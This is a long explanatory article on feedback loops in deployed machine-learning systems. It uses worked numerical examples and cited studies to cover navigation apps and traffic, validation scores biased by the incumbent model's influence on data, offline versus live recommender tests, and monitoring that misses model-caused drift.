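The same model settles if both roads flow freely. The proof also assumes that both roads stay congested. If fewer cars arrive than the two roads can let out together, the total queue shrinks, so on a real road the swings should end when the rush hour does.

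Bianchin and Pasqualetti propose limiting how quickly drivers react, which an app could do by changing how often it updates its suggestions. In the example with 1,000 drivers, suppose only a random tenth check the app each day and take the route that was faster the day before. The number on A then moves towards 750 and afterwards stays between 675 and 775. The travel times on the two routes never differ by more than a minute and a half.

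### How many drivers should follow the app

Even at equilibrium, traffic can be slower than necessary. If 625 drivers took A and 375 took B, the trips would take 16.25 and 18.75 minutes, and the average would be 17.19 minutes instead of 17.5. But the drivers on B could save time by switching, so an app that offers everyone the fastest route would send them to A.

So an app can help at first and lose the benefit as it becomes more popular. Suppose that drivers without the app split evenly between the routes out of habit:

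| Share of drivers who follow the app | Drivers on A | Time on A | Time on B | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 500 | 15 minutes | 20 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| 25% | 625 | 16.25 minutes | 18.75 minutes | 17.19 minutes |
| 50% | 750 | 17.5 minutes | 17.5 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| 100% | 750 | 17.5 minutes | 17.5 minutes | 17.5 minutes |

In *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks*, Toso, Frasca and Kibangou (2023) prove a more general version of this result and add limits on road capacity. They simulated a short one-lane route with a capacity of 900 vehicles an hour and a longer two-lane route with a capacity of 1,800. When 1,500 vehicles an hour arrived and app users closely followed its recommendations, average travel time was lowest if 27.5% of drivers used the app.

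At 2,100 vehicles an hour, the short route was full once about 15% of drivers used the app and followed its advice closely. Additional app users still tried to take it and queued at the entrance, although the two routes together could have carried all the traffic. If users reacted only weakly to differences in travel time, the short route did not fill until nearly everybody used the app. With the lighter traffic, weak compliance meant the average travel time fell slowly as app use grew, so more users were needed to get the full benefit.

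Toso and colleagues repeated the test in Aimsun, a program that simulates individual vehicles. The short route again filled up, and the queue outside grew before levelling off. Total travel time on the two routes fell because fewer cars were getting onto them, so anyone who judged the app by that figure alone would have seen an improvement.

Traffic always settles in the theoretical model of Toso and colleagues, whereas Bianchin and Pasqualetti found lasting swings, probably because the two models treat drivers and queues differently. Toso and colleagues assume that the split between the routes depends directly on current travel times, and that cars can't enter a full road. In Bianchin and Pasqualetti's model, drivers' preferences build up over time and queues grow on the roads themselves. Which model is more realistic probably varies by junction, and neither team tested its assumptions on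 the users of a real app.

### Florence, Milan and Rome

In a real city with thousands of roads, an app's effect depends on which ones it recommends. In *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services* (2024), Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues simulated the morning peak in three Italian cities. They estimated trips from the GPS records of private vehicles and requested routes from six services: Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and three versions of TomTom. They varied the share of drivers who followed a service's routes from 0% to 100%. The other drivers took roughly the fastest route, with small random errors to represent imperfect knowledge.

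The researchers measured route diversity, the number of road segments that at least one vehicle used. It rose very slightly at first, by about 1% at most. Once adoption passed a threshold of between 25% and 50%, depending on the city and the service, it fell. These are the results for heavy traffic:

| City | Fall in route diversity at full adoption | Share of CO₂ emissions on major roads, from no adoption to full adoption | Average CO₂ emissions per vehicle |
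| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Florence | 12% to 14% | 18% to 36% | Lowest at 70% to 80% adoption |
| Milan | 4% to 7% | 10% to 26% | With Google Maps and TomTom, 19% to 22% lower at full adoption; with Mapbox and Bing Maps, lowest at 60% to 70% adoption |
| Rome | 10% to 14% | 26% to 34% | Lowest at 20% to 70% adoption; with four of the six services, 0.5% to 9% higher at full adoption than with no app |

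The major roads make up only about 6% of the network. In Florence, the navigation services moved traffic onto a moderately busy main road, which reduced emissions until that road filled up. In Rome, they moved it onto already crowded roads. TomTom's eco-routing, which takes fuel consumption into account, had much the same effect, so making each route greener did not prevent the crowding.

Traffic can therefore become more concentrated without causing more harm. Pappalardo and colleagues treat congestion as an extreme case of concentration. In Milan, however, traffic became more concentrated while emissions fell by a fifth. In light traffic, full adoption of any of the six services reduced emissions in Florence and Milan, but in Rome three of the six slightly increased them.

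Arora and colleagues also found benefits in the 2021 Google study. They simulated traffic in Salt Lake City and estimated that Google Maps cut its users' travel time by 6.5% on average, and by 12.5% for users it sent on a different route from the one they would have taken. These figures imply that about half of users got a different route, if the rest saved no time. The simulation used traffic from the Covid-19 pandemic, and the researchers expected larger savings as congestion returned. The results for Rome suggest that these findings may not hold everywhere, at least if most drivers use the same service.

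Cornacchia and colleagues requested routes for future dates, so that the services would use typical traffic instead of live conditions. The routes therefore didn't account for the jams the simulated drivers were creating, and a live app might have spread the drivers out more. The services also never learned from the simulated traffic, so the study leaves out the feedback through the data. It is still good evidence that popular services send drivers to the same roads.

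### Google's live experiment

Simulations rely on assumptions about how drivers choose their routes. Laboratory experiments such as *Congestion Information and Efficiency*, published in *Management Science*, can replace these assumptions with the choices of real people. But a laboratory has no deployed app collecting data from the roads, so it is better suited to studying how people react to information than how an app learns from their choices.

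The strongest field evidence comes from a six-month Google experiment in ten large US cities, described in *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026). In each city, the researchers picked about 100 congested road segments. On treatment days, they penalized these segments in the routing algorithm so that Google Maps would recommend other routes with similar travel times. On control days, they used the normal algorithm.

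The two versions alternated from day to day across a whole city, which avoided comparing rerouted drivers with others who shared the same emptier roads.

The change affected fewer than 2% of trips. Speeds on the selected segments rose by about 2%, and fuel consumption there fell by 0.5% to 1%. Across all the roads that gained or lost traffic, speeds rose by about 0.35%, or 0.5% at peak times. A 0.35% increase in speed would shorten a 30-minute trip by about six seconds. In Atlanta, traffic moved from the central highway to many roads around the edge of the region, each of which took only a few extra cars.

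Arora and Kreidieh write that drivers who don't use navigation also benefit. This is plausible, since everyone on a road shares its speed, but the researchers report road speeds, not separate travel times for users and non-users.

The two-route example shows why the distinction could matter. If an app moves 20 of the 1,000 drivers from A to B, the average trip gets 5.5 seconds (about 0.5%) shorter. The 730 drivers still on A each save 12 seconds, while the 20 who moved and the 250 already on B each lose 12 seconds. Some of those 250 may never have used the app. In Google's experiment, drivers on the roads that took the extra traffic seem to have fared better. According to Arora and Kreidieh, these peripheral roads kept higher average speeds even when they carried more vehicles.

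The experiment shows that an app can measurably change a city's traffic by rerouting very few trips, and that Google's normal routing could be improved. But it compared two versions of Google Maps, so it doesn't show whether traffic would be better or worse without the app. It also doesn't measure the effect of learning from altered traffic, since both kinds of day took place in the same cities and each city's historical records presumably contained both.

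### Roads with too little data

An app collects many travel times from the roads it recommends and few from the others. Suppose a third route, C, takes 12 + n/100 minutes when n drivers use it, but the app still estimates 20 minutes because of past roadworks. It sends nobody there, so it gets no new times to correct the estimate. If the drivers knew how long C really takes, about 567 would take A, 67 would take B and 367 would take C. Each trip would take 15.7 minutes, nearly two minutes less than with the first two routes alone.

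As in lending, only one kind of mistake corrects itself. If the app's travel-time estimate for a road is too low, drivers go there and their phones record the delay. If the estimate is too high, drivers stay away, so the app doesn't collect the data it needs to correct it.

Bianchin and Pasqualetti's model contains a similar trap. Its drivers copy one another, so an unused road stays unused even if it is the fastest. This state is unstable, though, because a few drivers trying the road can start a shift towards it. Most real roads have some local traffic, so a complete lack of data is unlikely.

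But a few trips may not be enough for a good estimate. If individual trip times typically vary by four minutes, the average of three trips will typically be off by 2.3 minutes, compared with 0.2 minutes for 300 trips. The few drivers on a back street may also be unusual. A delivery van that stops at every other house could make the street look slower than it would be for through traffic.

An app has plenty of data on the roads it does recommend, but only for the amount of traffic it usually sends. If about 750 drivers take road A every morning, the recorded trips take 17.5 minutes. The true formula for n drivers, 10 + n/100, fits that time, but so do 2.5 + n/50 and a constant 17.5. If road B closes and all 1,000 drivers take A, the three formulas predict 20, 22.5 and 17.5 minutes.

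Holidays and accidents change the number of cars too, but they may also affect speeds in other ways. Google's experiment deliberately varied traffic on the same roads from day to day, so it would have produced some of the data needed to tell such formulas apart.

The records can also mislead other people who use them. Suppose everyone would take A without the app, but 250 of them take B because the app recommends it. The records then show a trip time of 17.5 minutes on A, rather than the 20 minutes it would take without the app. A city that used these records to decide whether to widen A would underestimate the congestion the app was preventing.

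Outsiders can't easily find out how companies deal with this. *Towards a Socially Optimal Multi-Modal Routing Platform* (2018) noted that Google's congestion model was not public, and Cornacchia and colleagues still describe the services' algorithms as opaque. Mapbox's routing option is meant to minimise the probability of slowdowns given current and historical traffic, but knowing those inputs isn't enough to tell whether a model separates the cars an app sent from those that would have come anyway.

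### Learning who follows the advice

To separate those two groups of cars, an app needs a count of the drivers who follow its recommendations. Guo, Shen and colleagues studied this problem in *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (November 2026). Their planner directs people out of a threatened area without advance information on how many will comply. Each traveller either follows the recommended route or takes a familiar one, which the researchers assume is the shortest route on empty roads.

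The app learns about compliance only from recommendations that differ from a driver's usual route. For example, suppose all 1,000 drivers usually take A, and the app recommends A to 900 of them and B to the other 100. If 60 cars take B, about 60% of drivers seem willing to change their route. The trips of the 900 drivers sent to A add no information about compliance, because those drivers would have taken A anyway. If the app recommended A to everyone, every trip would match its recommendation, but it would learn nothing about whether drivers follow its advice.

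The next round of advice depends on this estimate. If 60% of drivers comply, the app has to recommend B to about 417 drivers for 250 to take it. But bad advice can lower compliance later. Guo and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on guidance after poor recommendations, and their model lets compliance depend on how well recent recommendations worked.

The planner therefore has to consider current congestion, future compliance and what it can learn. Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which improves a decision rule by trial and error, to find a policy. They tested it in simulations based on the highway network of eastern Massachusetts. It gave lower costs, both on average and in the worst cases, than policies that considered only the current period, even when those policies had the exact compliance figures. This suggests that planning ahead was valuable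 in itself.

The method needs more evidence before anyone relies on it for commuting. It assumes that people decide whether to follow the advice by a fixed rule, and that those who reject it take a predictable route. Commuters have more choices than that and can change their habits over months.

### "The app updates every few minutes"

The pump company waits three months for a new model, but a navigation app can detect a traffic jam while it is still forming and correct itself. If the app wrongly estimates that A will take 12 minutes and sends everyone there, the first drivers' phones report low speeds, and the app can send later drivers to B. On busy roads this should quickly remove most errors about current conditions, whether they come from an accident or from a bad historical estimate.

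Frequent updates help less on quiet roads, because they add little information when nobody is driving there. A road that an app wrongly marks as closed is an extreme case. Drivers who ignored the app could still use the A9, and their phones could in principle have shown that it was open, but the disruption lasted all weekend.

Frequent updates also don't guarantee stable traffic. The app in Bianchin and Pasqualetti's model has exact information at every moment, and traffic still swings from one road to the other. They point out that a travel time based on current conditions can differ greatly from the time a driver needs, because traffic changes during the trip. *Towards a Socially Optimal Multi-Modal Routing Platform* calls routing based on current conditions reactive, since drivers change their plans only after congestion has formed. An app could do better by counting the drivers it has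 just sent to a road before their phones report a delay, but it would need a good estimate of how many drivers follow its directions.

At equilibrium, the app correctly predicts 17.5 minutes on both routes, but a different split would save the drivers 19 seconds on average. More accurate predictions can't produce that saving. The app would have to send some drivers on a slower route, as Google did in its experiment when it preferred alternatives with similar travel times.

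Live data also don't help predict traffic under different conditions. Someone who asks in the evening how long tomorrow's commute will take needs a forecast based on past mornings, when the app influenced the traffic. That forecast may be very accurate if the app gives similar advice tomorrow. It is less reliable if the company has just changed its routing algorithm, because the old travel times partly reflect the old advice.

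## Validation scores on data the model has shaped

Before engineers release a new version of a model, they usually test it on past cases they kept out of its training data. They might set aside a random fifth of the rows, train on the rest and measure how often the model is right on that fifth. A good validation score is evidence that the model would do about as well on other cases collected in the same way.

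If an earlier version of the model influenced which cases got a label, or what happened to them, the training and test rows have the same gaps and altered outcomes, because that influence came before the data was split. Testing on the latest month instead of a random fifth of the data doesn't help if the earlier version was in use that month too.

Suppose a water company has two equally large groups of pipes, A and B, with 50 leaks in each. Inspectors follow an old model and check 80% of the pipes in A and 20% of those in B, so they find 40 leaks in A and 10 in B. The engineers want a new model that predicts which group a leak is in. A model that always answers "A" is right for 80% of the recorded leaks but only 50% of all leaks. A random test set drawn from the records has the same imbalance on average, so the validation score would also be about 80%. Collecting more records the same way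 would make that score more precise but would not bring it closer to 50%.

A second model uses pressure readings and picks the right group for 70% of the leaks in A and 70% of those in B. It is the better model, but its 70% score on the recorded leaks is lower than that of a model that has learned only where the inspectors go.

### Missing labels, caused outcomes and borrowed test data

Leaks that nobody found distort the score in the example because they are missing from the test data. A lender has the same problem if it tests a credit model only on people who got a loan.

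A score can also be wrong when every case has a label, if the prediction helped cause the outcome. In Khritankov's house-price simulation, the model's score on held-out sales rose because buyers and sellers followed its estimates. Suppose some similar houses would sell for $100,000 without an estimate, but the model in use values them at $120,000. If 70% of buyers pay $120,000 and the rest pay $100,000, the model's average error is $6,000. A new model that predicts $100,000 has an average error of $14,000, although it correctly predicts what the houses would sell for if nobody used a model.

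Comparisons are also unfair when the model in use (the incumbent) has chosen the data on which engineers test a possible replacement (the challenger). Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2021), in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*, give an example from Yahoo!'s music service. They had ordinary ratings, which came from people using the service, and 54,000 ratings of songs that Yahoo! had picked at random for 5,400 users. They trained two models on ordinary ratings and measured nDCG, which is higher when the songs a user likes are near the top of the model's list:

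| Test data | BPR, a ranking model | MF, a rating model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All held-out ordinary ratings | 0.270 | 0.266 |
| The five most-rated songs (8% of those ratings) | 0.622 | 0.330 |
| The other 995 songs (92%) | 0.218 | 0.250 |
| Randomly chosen songs | 0.169 | 0.172 |

BPR scores higher on the ordinary test because of five songs that the service had presumably shown very often. MF does slightly better on randomly chosen songs. The differences are small, and the researchers picked this pair to illustrate a reversal, so the example shows how the problem arises but not how common it is.

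### Scores that are too low

A model that works well can score badly when people act on its predictions. In the earlier example of a thousand pumps, technicians overhauled all 200 flagged pumps, 80 of which would otherwise have failed. None of the 200 failed, so every alarm looks false in the log, although 40% were correct. The model's AUC would have been 0.83 without the overhauls, but it is 0.40 on the recorded outcomes, which is worse than guessing.

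Missing labels can also lower a score. Suppose a lender's model sorts 300 applicants into three equal bands, with default rates of 10%, 30% and 80%, and the lender refuses the riskiest band. The model's AUC would be 0.82 if everyone got a loan. Among the accepted applicants it is 0.66, because the test no longer includes the people who were easiest to tell apart from the rest. The default rate in the data also falls from 40% to 20%, which makes the applicants look safer than they are.

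Khatami, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Offline Evaluation*, found errors in both directions for a single model. They used a public data set in which 290 people each rated 24 coats they had chosen themselves and 16 chosen at random.

| Measure | Self-chosen coats | Random coats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUC | 0.751 | 0.791 |
| Precision (share of predicted likes that were correct) | 0.454 | 0.664 |
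| Recall (share of actual likes that the model predicted) | 0.698 | 0.221 |

Recall alone would make the model look three times as good as it was on random coats, while precision would make it look worse than it was. Because shoppers selected the coats, this is evidence about selective labels in general, not about a deployed algorithm.

### Recommenders on better test data

Researchers call a test on stored data "offline" and a test on current users "live" or "online". Most academic work on recommenders relies on offline tests, because few researchers outside the platforms can run live ones (*Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, 2026).

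In *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020) compared eleven recommenders in six simulated environments. They first tested each one offline, then had it repeatedly make recommendations, collect ratings and retrain. In all six environments, recommenders with better offline scores tended to get higher user ratings, although offline improvements beyond a certain point brought little extra benefit. But the eleven included one recommender that guessed at random and one that had access to the true ratings, and such extremes make a correlation easier to find.

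Krauth and colleagues drew the initial ratings uniformly at random to avoid the bias a deployed recommender would have introduced, so their result applies to a platform with unusually clean data. Even so, the offline test missed some effects of deployment. A recommender that always suggested the most popular items scored about the same offline as random guessing. In one environment, though, it did much better once in use, because its recommendations made users more interested in the topics it promoted.

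Jadidinejad and colleagues ranked 104 models on ordinary held-out ratings, with the bias left in, and again on ratings of random items. They measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. It was 0.62 for Yahoo! and 0.20 for the coats. If there are no ties, the ordinary test put about 81% of the pairs of models in the right order for Yahoo! and 60% for the coats, compared with 50% for guessing.

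More recent results are worse. Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, used two data sets in which some users had given feedback on far more items than usual. One comes from the film site MovieLens, where 51 users judged a large pool of films. The other, KuaiRec, comes from a Chinese video platform that showed 1,411 users nearly all of 3,327 videos. The researchers tested about a hundred versions of various models on each data set, using many variants of the ordinary held-out test.

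For MovieLens, τ ranged from −0.08 to 0.43, depending on the test's design. The best model on the fuller data scored 0.323 there but 0.177 on an ordinary test, where it ranked 40th. For KuaiRec, τ was negative in every case, from −0.17 to −0.59. At −0.59, the ordinary test put about four in five pairs of models in the wrong order.

This doesn't mean platforms should favor the models that score worse in their tests. Parajuli and colleagues point out that they treated viewing times as ratings, which may have hurt some models' performance in the ordinary test, and that they couldn't split the KuaiRec data by date. They didn't measure how much each factor contributed. Neither study tested its models with live users, so although the fuller data are a better reference than ordinary logs, they don't show how the models would perform in use.

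### What companies find in live tests

Companies that do run live tests report mixed results on how well offline gains predict live ones. *Heterogeneous Ranking in Industrial-Scale Recommender Systems* (2026) describes several week-long experiments on 1% of the traffic of Discover, a content feed with hundreds of millions of daily users. The live gains closely matched the offline ones. At LinkedIn, *PAIR* (2026) reports a large offline improvement in recommending people and a smaller live one.

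This kind of gap can have causes other than a feedback loop. *PAIR* attributes it to a second model, which re-ranks the candidates before users see them, and to limits set by the product. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) found that part of the gap for another model came from software bugs in the live system. It also warns that the offline AUC is inflated if the test data omits some of the posts users ignored. Engineers should rule out such causes before they attribute the gap to a feedback loop.

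Published comparisons probably also make offline tests look more reliable than they are, because companies tend to write papers about models that succeeded live rather than ones that did well offline and then failed.

A platform can check which offline measures have predicted live results before. *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (2025) did this in a large experiment at the German online retailer OTTO. It found one measure that predicted how often a click led to a purchase, and a combination of two that predicted the number of units sold. A platform would have to repeat this check from time to time, since the relationship between offline measures and live results could change as the model changes the data.

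### A lender's test against random loans

Kozodoi and colleagues measured this error more directly in lending, and concluded that selective labels harm the evaluation of credit models more than their training. In a simulation, they estimated from accepted applicants that about 1.4% of the loans a model approved would go bad. When they applied the model to new applicants from the whole population, 21% of the loans it approved went bad.

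They then used the random loans from Monedo to check three ways of estimating a real model's performance:

| Test method | Typical error in AUC | Typical error in the share of bad loans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted applicants only | 0.123 | 3.6 percentage points |
| Accepted applicants, reweighted to resemble all applicants | 0.128 | 3.2 points |
| Accepted and refused applicants, with simulated labels for the refused | 0.011 | 1.3 points |

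An error of 0.12 is large on a measure where random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The last method, Bayesian evaluation, keeps the real labels of accepted applicants and draws a random label for each refused one, using the default probability from an existing credit score. It then calculates the model's performance on all applicants, repeats this with new random labels, and averages the results.

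In a calculation with assumed loan sizes and interest rates, using this method to decide how many applicants to accept raised the return by up to 5.7 cents per dollar lent. The researchers' best method for correcting the training data added at most 2.1 cents.

This is strong evidence from one lender, but the method is partly circular. If the old score wrongly rates self-employed applicants as bad risks, most of their simulated labels will be defaults. A new model that correctly rates them as good risks will then do worse on the test. The simulated labels presumably worked well at Monedo because the old score was roughly right on average, but it could still have been wrong about some groups. In simulations, the method still beat testing on accepted applicants when the researchers added a lot of noise to the old score, but random noise matters less here than a consistent error about one kind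 of applicant.

### "Deploy if the validation score improves"

Many teams release a new model if it beats the deployed one on recent data. Jadidinejad and colleagues point out that this test measures how well the new model reproduces the interactions collected under the deployed model, rather than how well it serves users.

At the water company, the rule would choose the model that always answers "A" over the one that uses pressure readings. Suppose the company releases the always-"A" model and moves all inspections to group A. With the same number of inspections as before, the inspectors find all 50 leaks there. The total found is unchanged, and the model's validation score rises from 80% to 100%. A manager looking at those two figures would see no problem, even though nobody is looking for the 50 leaks in group B any more and so no later challenger can earn a point for predicting one of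 them.

The problem gets worse when a team tests many challenger models, because the highest score tends to go to a model that shares the bias of the test data. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) describes AI agents that develop recommendation models largely on their own. In about 25 days, 560 of their 636 completed experiments beat the offline baseline. Releasing every version that beat it would have meant about 22 releases a day.

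Companies therefore usually add a live test. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) describes the process as a funnel in which offline estimates, which take few resources, remove most candidates, and only the few that remain are tested on real users. The live test can catch a bad model that scored well offline, but a good model that scored badly has already been removed.

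When acting on the predictions prevents the outcome, however, a release rule can select a model that contradicts the incumbent. In the thousand-pump example, a challenger that reversed the alarm's ranking would have an AUC of 0.60 on the recorded outcomes, against 0.40 for the alarm, so the company would replace a useful model with the challenger.

A stricter rule would require a lead large enough to survive the change that the challenger causes. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) proposes something similar for chatbots, where a new model can change what people ask. Suppose each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, and the new model leads by 0.05 on questions collected under the old one. If the new model changes the mix of questions by at most 3%, its average score can fall by at most 0.03, so it will still be ahead in live use. If the mix could change by 10%, the score could fall by more than the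 lead, and the company needs a live test. The paper suggests estimating the likely change from past releases, which is reasonable if the new model resembles the earlier ones.

### Old data and independent labels

The simplest defence is to keep a test set collected before the first model went into use. On that data, the pump company's alarm would score 0.83 and the reversed version 0.17, so the company would be unlikely to release the reversed version by mistake.

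But human decisions also shaped the data from before the model. A lender's oldest records describe people whom loan officers chose, and a factory's oldest records describe machines that crews already serviced. The data also age. If the company has since bought a different type of pump, a challenger may do worse on the old test because it has adapted to the new pumps. When a challenger wins on recent data and loses on old data, engineers can't tell from the scores alone whether the world has changed or the incumbent has distorted the records. The disagreement is still a good reason to investigate before release. Some organisations can't make this comparison, because they never saved the old data or have used some model for as long as their records go back.

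A company can instead collect current labels for cases it selects without regard to the model. If the water company inspected a random 20% of the pipes in both groups, it would expect to find ten leaks in each. The model that always answers "A" would score about 50%, and the one with pressure readings about 70%. With only 20 leaks, though, chance could easily hide the difference, so the company would need to inspect more pipes or combine several rounds of inspections.

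The cost of collecting random data depends on what it takes to get each label. Two thirds of Monedo's random loans went bad, while a platform loses much less by showing a few random items. *ACT* (2025) describes a recommender that showed randomly chosen pairs of items on a small fraction of requests to get test data without the usual selection.

Sometimes a separate judge can supply the label without changing what users see. *SAGE* (2026) uses a model to judge the relevance of search results and can label more than 100 million query-result pairs a week. During one failure, its measure of poor results rose by 40% in a week, but the ratio of dismissed jobs to job applications barely moved, so a test based on users' behaviour would have missed the problem. However, a judge trained on clicks would bring back the bias it was supposed to avoid, and even a good judge measures relevance, not whether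 someone gets a job.

Independent labels help most when labels are missing or the deployed model has chosen the cases, and much less when the prediction has changed the outcome. If most house buyers have seen a pricing service's estimate, a random sample of sales contains the same distorted prices as the full records, however carefully somebody checks them. The service would need prices from sales in which neither the buyer nor the seller had seen an estimate.

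## Why monitoring misses the drift, and how it can be detected

Once a model is in use, its team usually follows it on a dashboard, a page of charts with alarms that go off when a figure leaves its normal range. The charts typically cover the model's inputs, its predictions and its recent errors. Each kind works only under certain conditions, and a feedback loop can break them:

| What the dashboard tracks | When it works | How a feedback loop gets past it |
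| --- | --- | --- |
| Distribution of the inputs | Harmful changes also alter the inputs | Ward patients arrive with the same vital signs as before, but nurses act on the alerts and fewer patients go into shock |
| Distribution of the predictions | Predictions shift only when the inputs or the software change | Every retraining shifts the predictions, so engineers expect it |
| Error on recent labels | The predictions have not affected the labels | House buyers pay what the model estimated |
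| Difference from a moving baseline | The recent past was normal | The loop has already changed the recent past |

Labels often arrive late or never, so many teams rely on charts of the inputs. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that detecting a shift in the data doesn't show how the shift affects the model. It proposes a way to estimate that effect, which separates changes in the population from faults in the software that prepares the data. A change that the model itself causes would presumably count as a change in the population. The inputs can also look normal while the model gets worse, as *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) found in simulated data when only the outcomes changed.

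In *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining*, Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues (2025) make the common assumption that drift comes from "uncontrollable external factors". They studied models that predict failures of disks and computing jobs. Training on only the newest data cut energy use by up to 25%, and retraining only when a detector found a change cut it by up to 40%. But if operators replace the disks that a model flags, the newest data are also the data that the model has affected most.

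### A dashboard during the loop

In Hardt's video example with a feedback coefficient of 0.5, people would watch for 1 minute without the model's influence, but retraining takes the prediction from 1 minute towards 2:

| Version | Prediction | Average watch time | Error on the dashboard | Distance from 1 minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| After one retraining | 1.5 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
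| After two | 1.75 | 1.875 | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| Limit | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Each retraining halves the measured error but moves the prediction further from how long people would watch without the model. Only the first version predicts that time correctly, and it has the largest error on the dashboard.

Watch times also vary for other reasons, which makes even the improvement hard to see. If they typically differ from the average by a minute, the root-mean-square error falls only from 1.12 minutes to 1.03 and then 1.01, so a chart of the error would not prompt an investigation.

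The other charts don't help much either. The inputs don't change, because they describe the same videos throughout. The prediction rises by 50% at the first retraining, 17% at the second and 7% at the third, so an alarm set at 20% goes off only at the first, when engineers expect a change. Watch time rises towards 2 minutes, which a manager would probably welcome even though the video is no better.

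### Slow changes and prevented failures

Suppose the average risk that the pump company's model predicts falls by 2% a month because repaired pumps keep entering the data as healthy. An alarm goes off if the latest figure differs by more than 10% from the average of the previous three months. The figure is always about 4% below that average, so the alarm never goes off, even though the predicted risk falls by 38% over two years.

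A fixed baseline from the launch would trigger the alarm in the sixth month, but it would also react to every hot summer and every new type of pump. A team that gets many such alarms may stop investigating them. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the differences from an expected value and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. This makes it better at catching small, persistent changes, but it can't show what caused them.

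Prevented failures produce charts that seem to contradict each other. In the example of a thousand pumps, the plant's chart shows monthly breakdowns falling from 100 to 20, while the model's chart shows that none of its 200 alarms was followed by a breakdown. A manager who sees only the plant's chart might decide that the pumps have become reliable and cut the overhauls, while an engineer who sees only the model's chart might withdraw the model. Either mistake would bring back the 80 breakdowns a month that the overhauls had prevented.

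Ansari, Baur and Admon measured this illusion in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026), using simulations of a clinical model whose true performance never changed. When the share of patients who got treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the model's observed sensitivity (the share of bad outcomes it flags) was about 40% too low in relative terms, and its observed precision was about 65% too low.

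Their correction adds the prevented outcomes back. For the pumps, precision becomes (0 + 80)/200, or 40%, and sensitivity becomes 80/(20 + 80), or 80%. Both are correct, but only because we know the overhauls prevented 80 failures. If the company thought the overhauls had prevented 40, it would calculate a precision of 20% and a sensitivity of 67%.

Ansari and colleagues use the effect of treatment on the patients who received it before and after the model's release to estimate how many outcomes were prevented. This worked well in their simulations, but in a real hospital, unrecorded reasons for treatment could bias the estimate, as in the earlier example of frail patients.

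### Two explanations for the same records

Retraining is a suitable response to exogenous drift, which comes from outside the model, but it may prolong endogenous drift, which the model causes. A team therefore needs to tell the two apart, although Lee and Zrnic note that real drift is rarely purely one or the other.

Suppose the video platform records average watch times of 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 minutes in three successive rounds. The feedback loop in the table would produce these figures, but so would an audience that was growing fonder of the video regardless of the model's predictions. The model would also go through the same versions in both cases, because each version predicts the previous round's average. No analysis of these averages can separate the two explanations. If the platform stopped acting on the predictions, however, watch time would fall back to 1 minute if the loop had caused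 the rise, and stay near 1.875 minutes if the audience had changed.

Records of individual cases contain more information, but they are easy to misread. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, explain that a test comparing the outcomes of cases with high and low predictions will often detect feedback where there is none. A good model gives high predictions to cases in which the outcome was already likely, so the outcomes will differ even if the predictions have no effect.

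A sharp cutoff sometimes makes it possible to measure the effect of acting on a model's predictions. At the pump company, the pump ranked 50th gets a visit and the pump ranked 51st does not, though the two are probably in much the same condition. Over enough weeks, comparing pumps just above and just below the cutoff would show how a visit affects pumps ranked near it, but not how it affects those at the top of the list.

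In 2022, *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* still listed this distinction as a research problem for clinical models. Most proposed solutions deliberately change some predictions.

### Adding noise to the predictions

Wager and colleagues proposed adding a small random number to each prediction before publishing it. The team records this noise and later checks whether it is related to the model's next predictions for the same cases. Because the noise is random, it is unrelated to the season or the quality of a video. If cases with positive noise tend to get higher predictions next time, the published predictions must have caused the difference.

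A correlation between today's and tomorrow's predictions would not be enough, because the two are nearly always similar, with or without feedback.

In the simplest version, raising today's prediction by one unit raises tomorrow's by β units. Let νᵢ be the noise added to case i, and let yᵢ be the next prediction for that case, measured from the average. The estimate of β is the slope of a least-squares line:

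β̂ = Σνᵢyᵢ / Σνᵢ².

For example, if predictions the team raised by 0.1 are later 0.05 above average, and those it lowered by 0.1 are 0.05 below, the estimate is 0.5.

The standard error of this estimate is roughly s/(σ√n), where s is the standard deviation of the next predictions, σ is the standard deviation of the noise and n is the number of cases. With s = 1, σ = 0.1 and 100,000 cases, it is about 0.03, so a coefficient of 0.5 would be clear but one of 0.05 would be hard to distinguish from zero. With the company's 2,000 pumps, the standard error would be 0.22, and the test could easily miss a coefficient of 0.4. Halving the noise reduces precision as much as losing three quarters of the cases.

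Wager and colleagues improve the precision by first estimating the next prediction from the current one, then relating the noise only to the difference between the estimated and actual values. If the current prediction explains 90% of the variance in the next one, the pump company's standard error falls to 0.07, which would otherwise require ten times as many pumps.

The full version of the test allows for feedback that is stronger at some prediction levels than at others, or that jumps at a threshold. It can't measure an effect that is the same at every level, because the noise raises or lowers predictions but never removes them.

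The researchers tried this on a search-engine classifier that Google was about to connect more closely to other predictive systems. They took about 100,000 records from its logs, fitted the model on half of them and simulated feedback in the other half over five periods. In the simulation, about half a dozen rules raised certain features whenever the published prediction was above zero. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 on the log-odds scale, so an increase of one standard deviation would turn a prediction of 50% into 52.5%.

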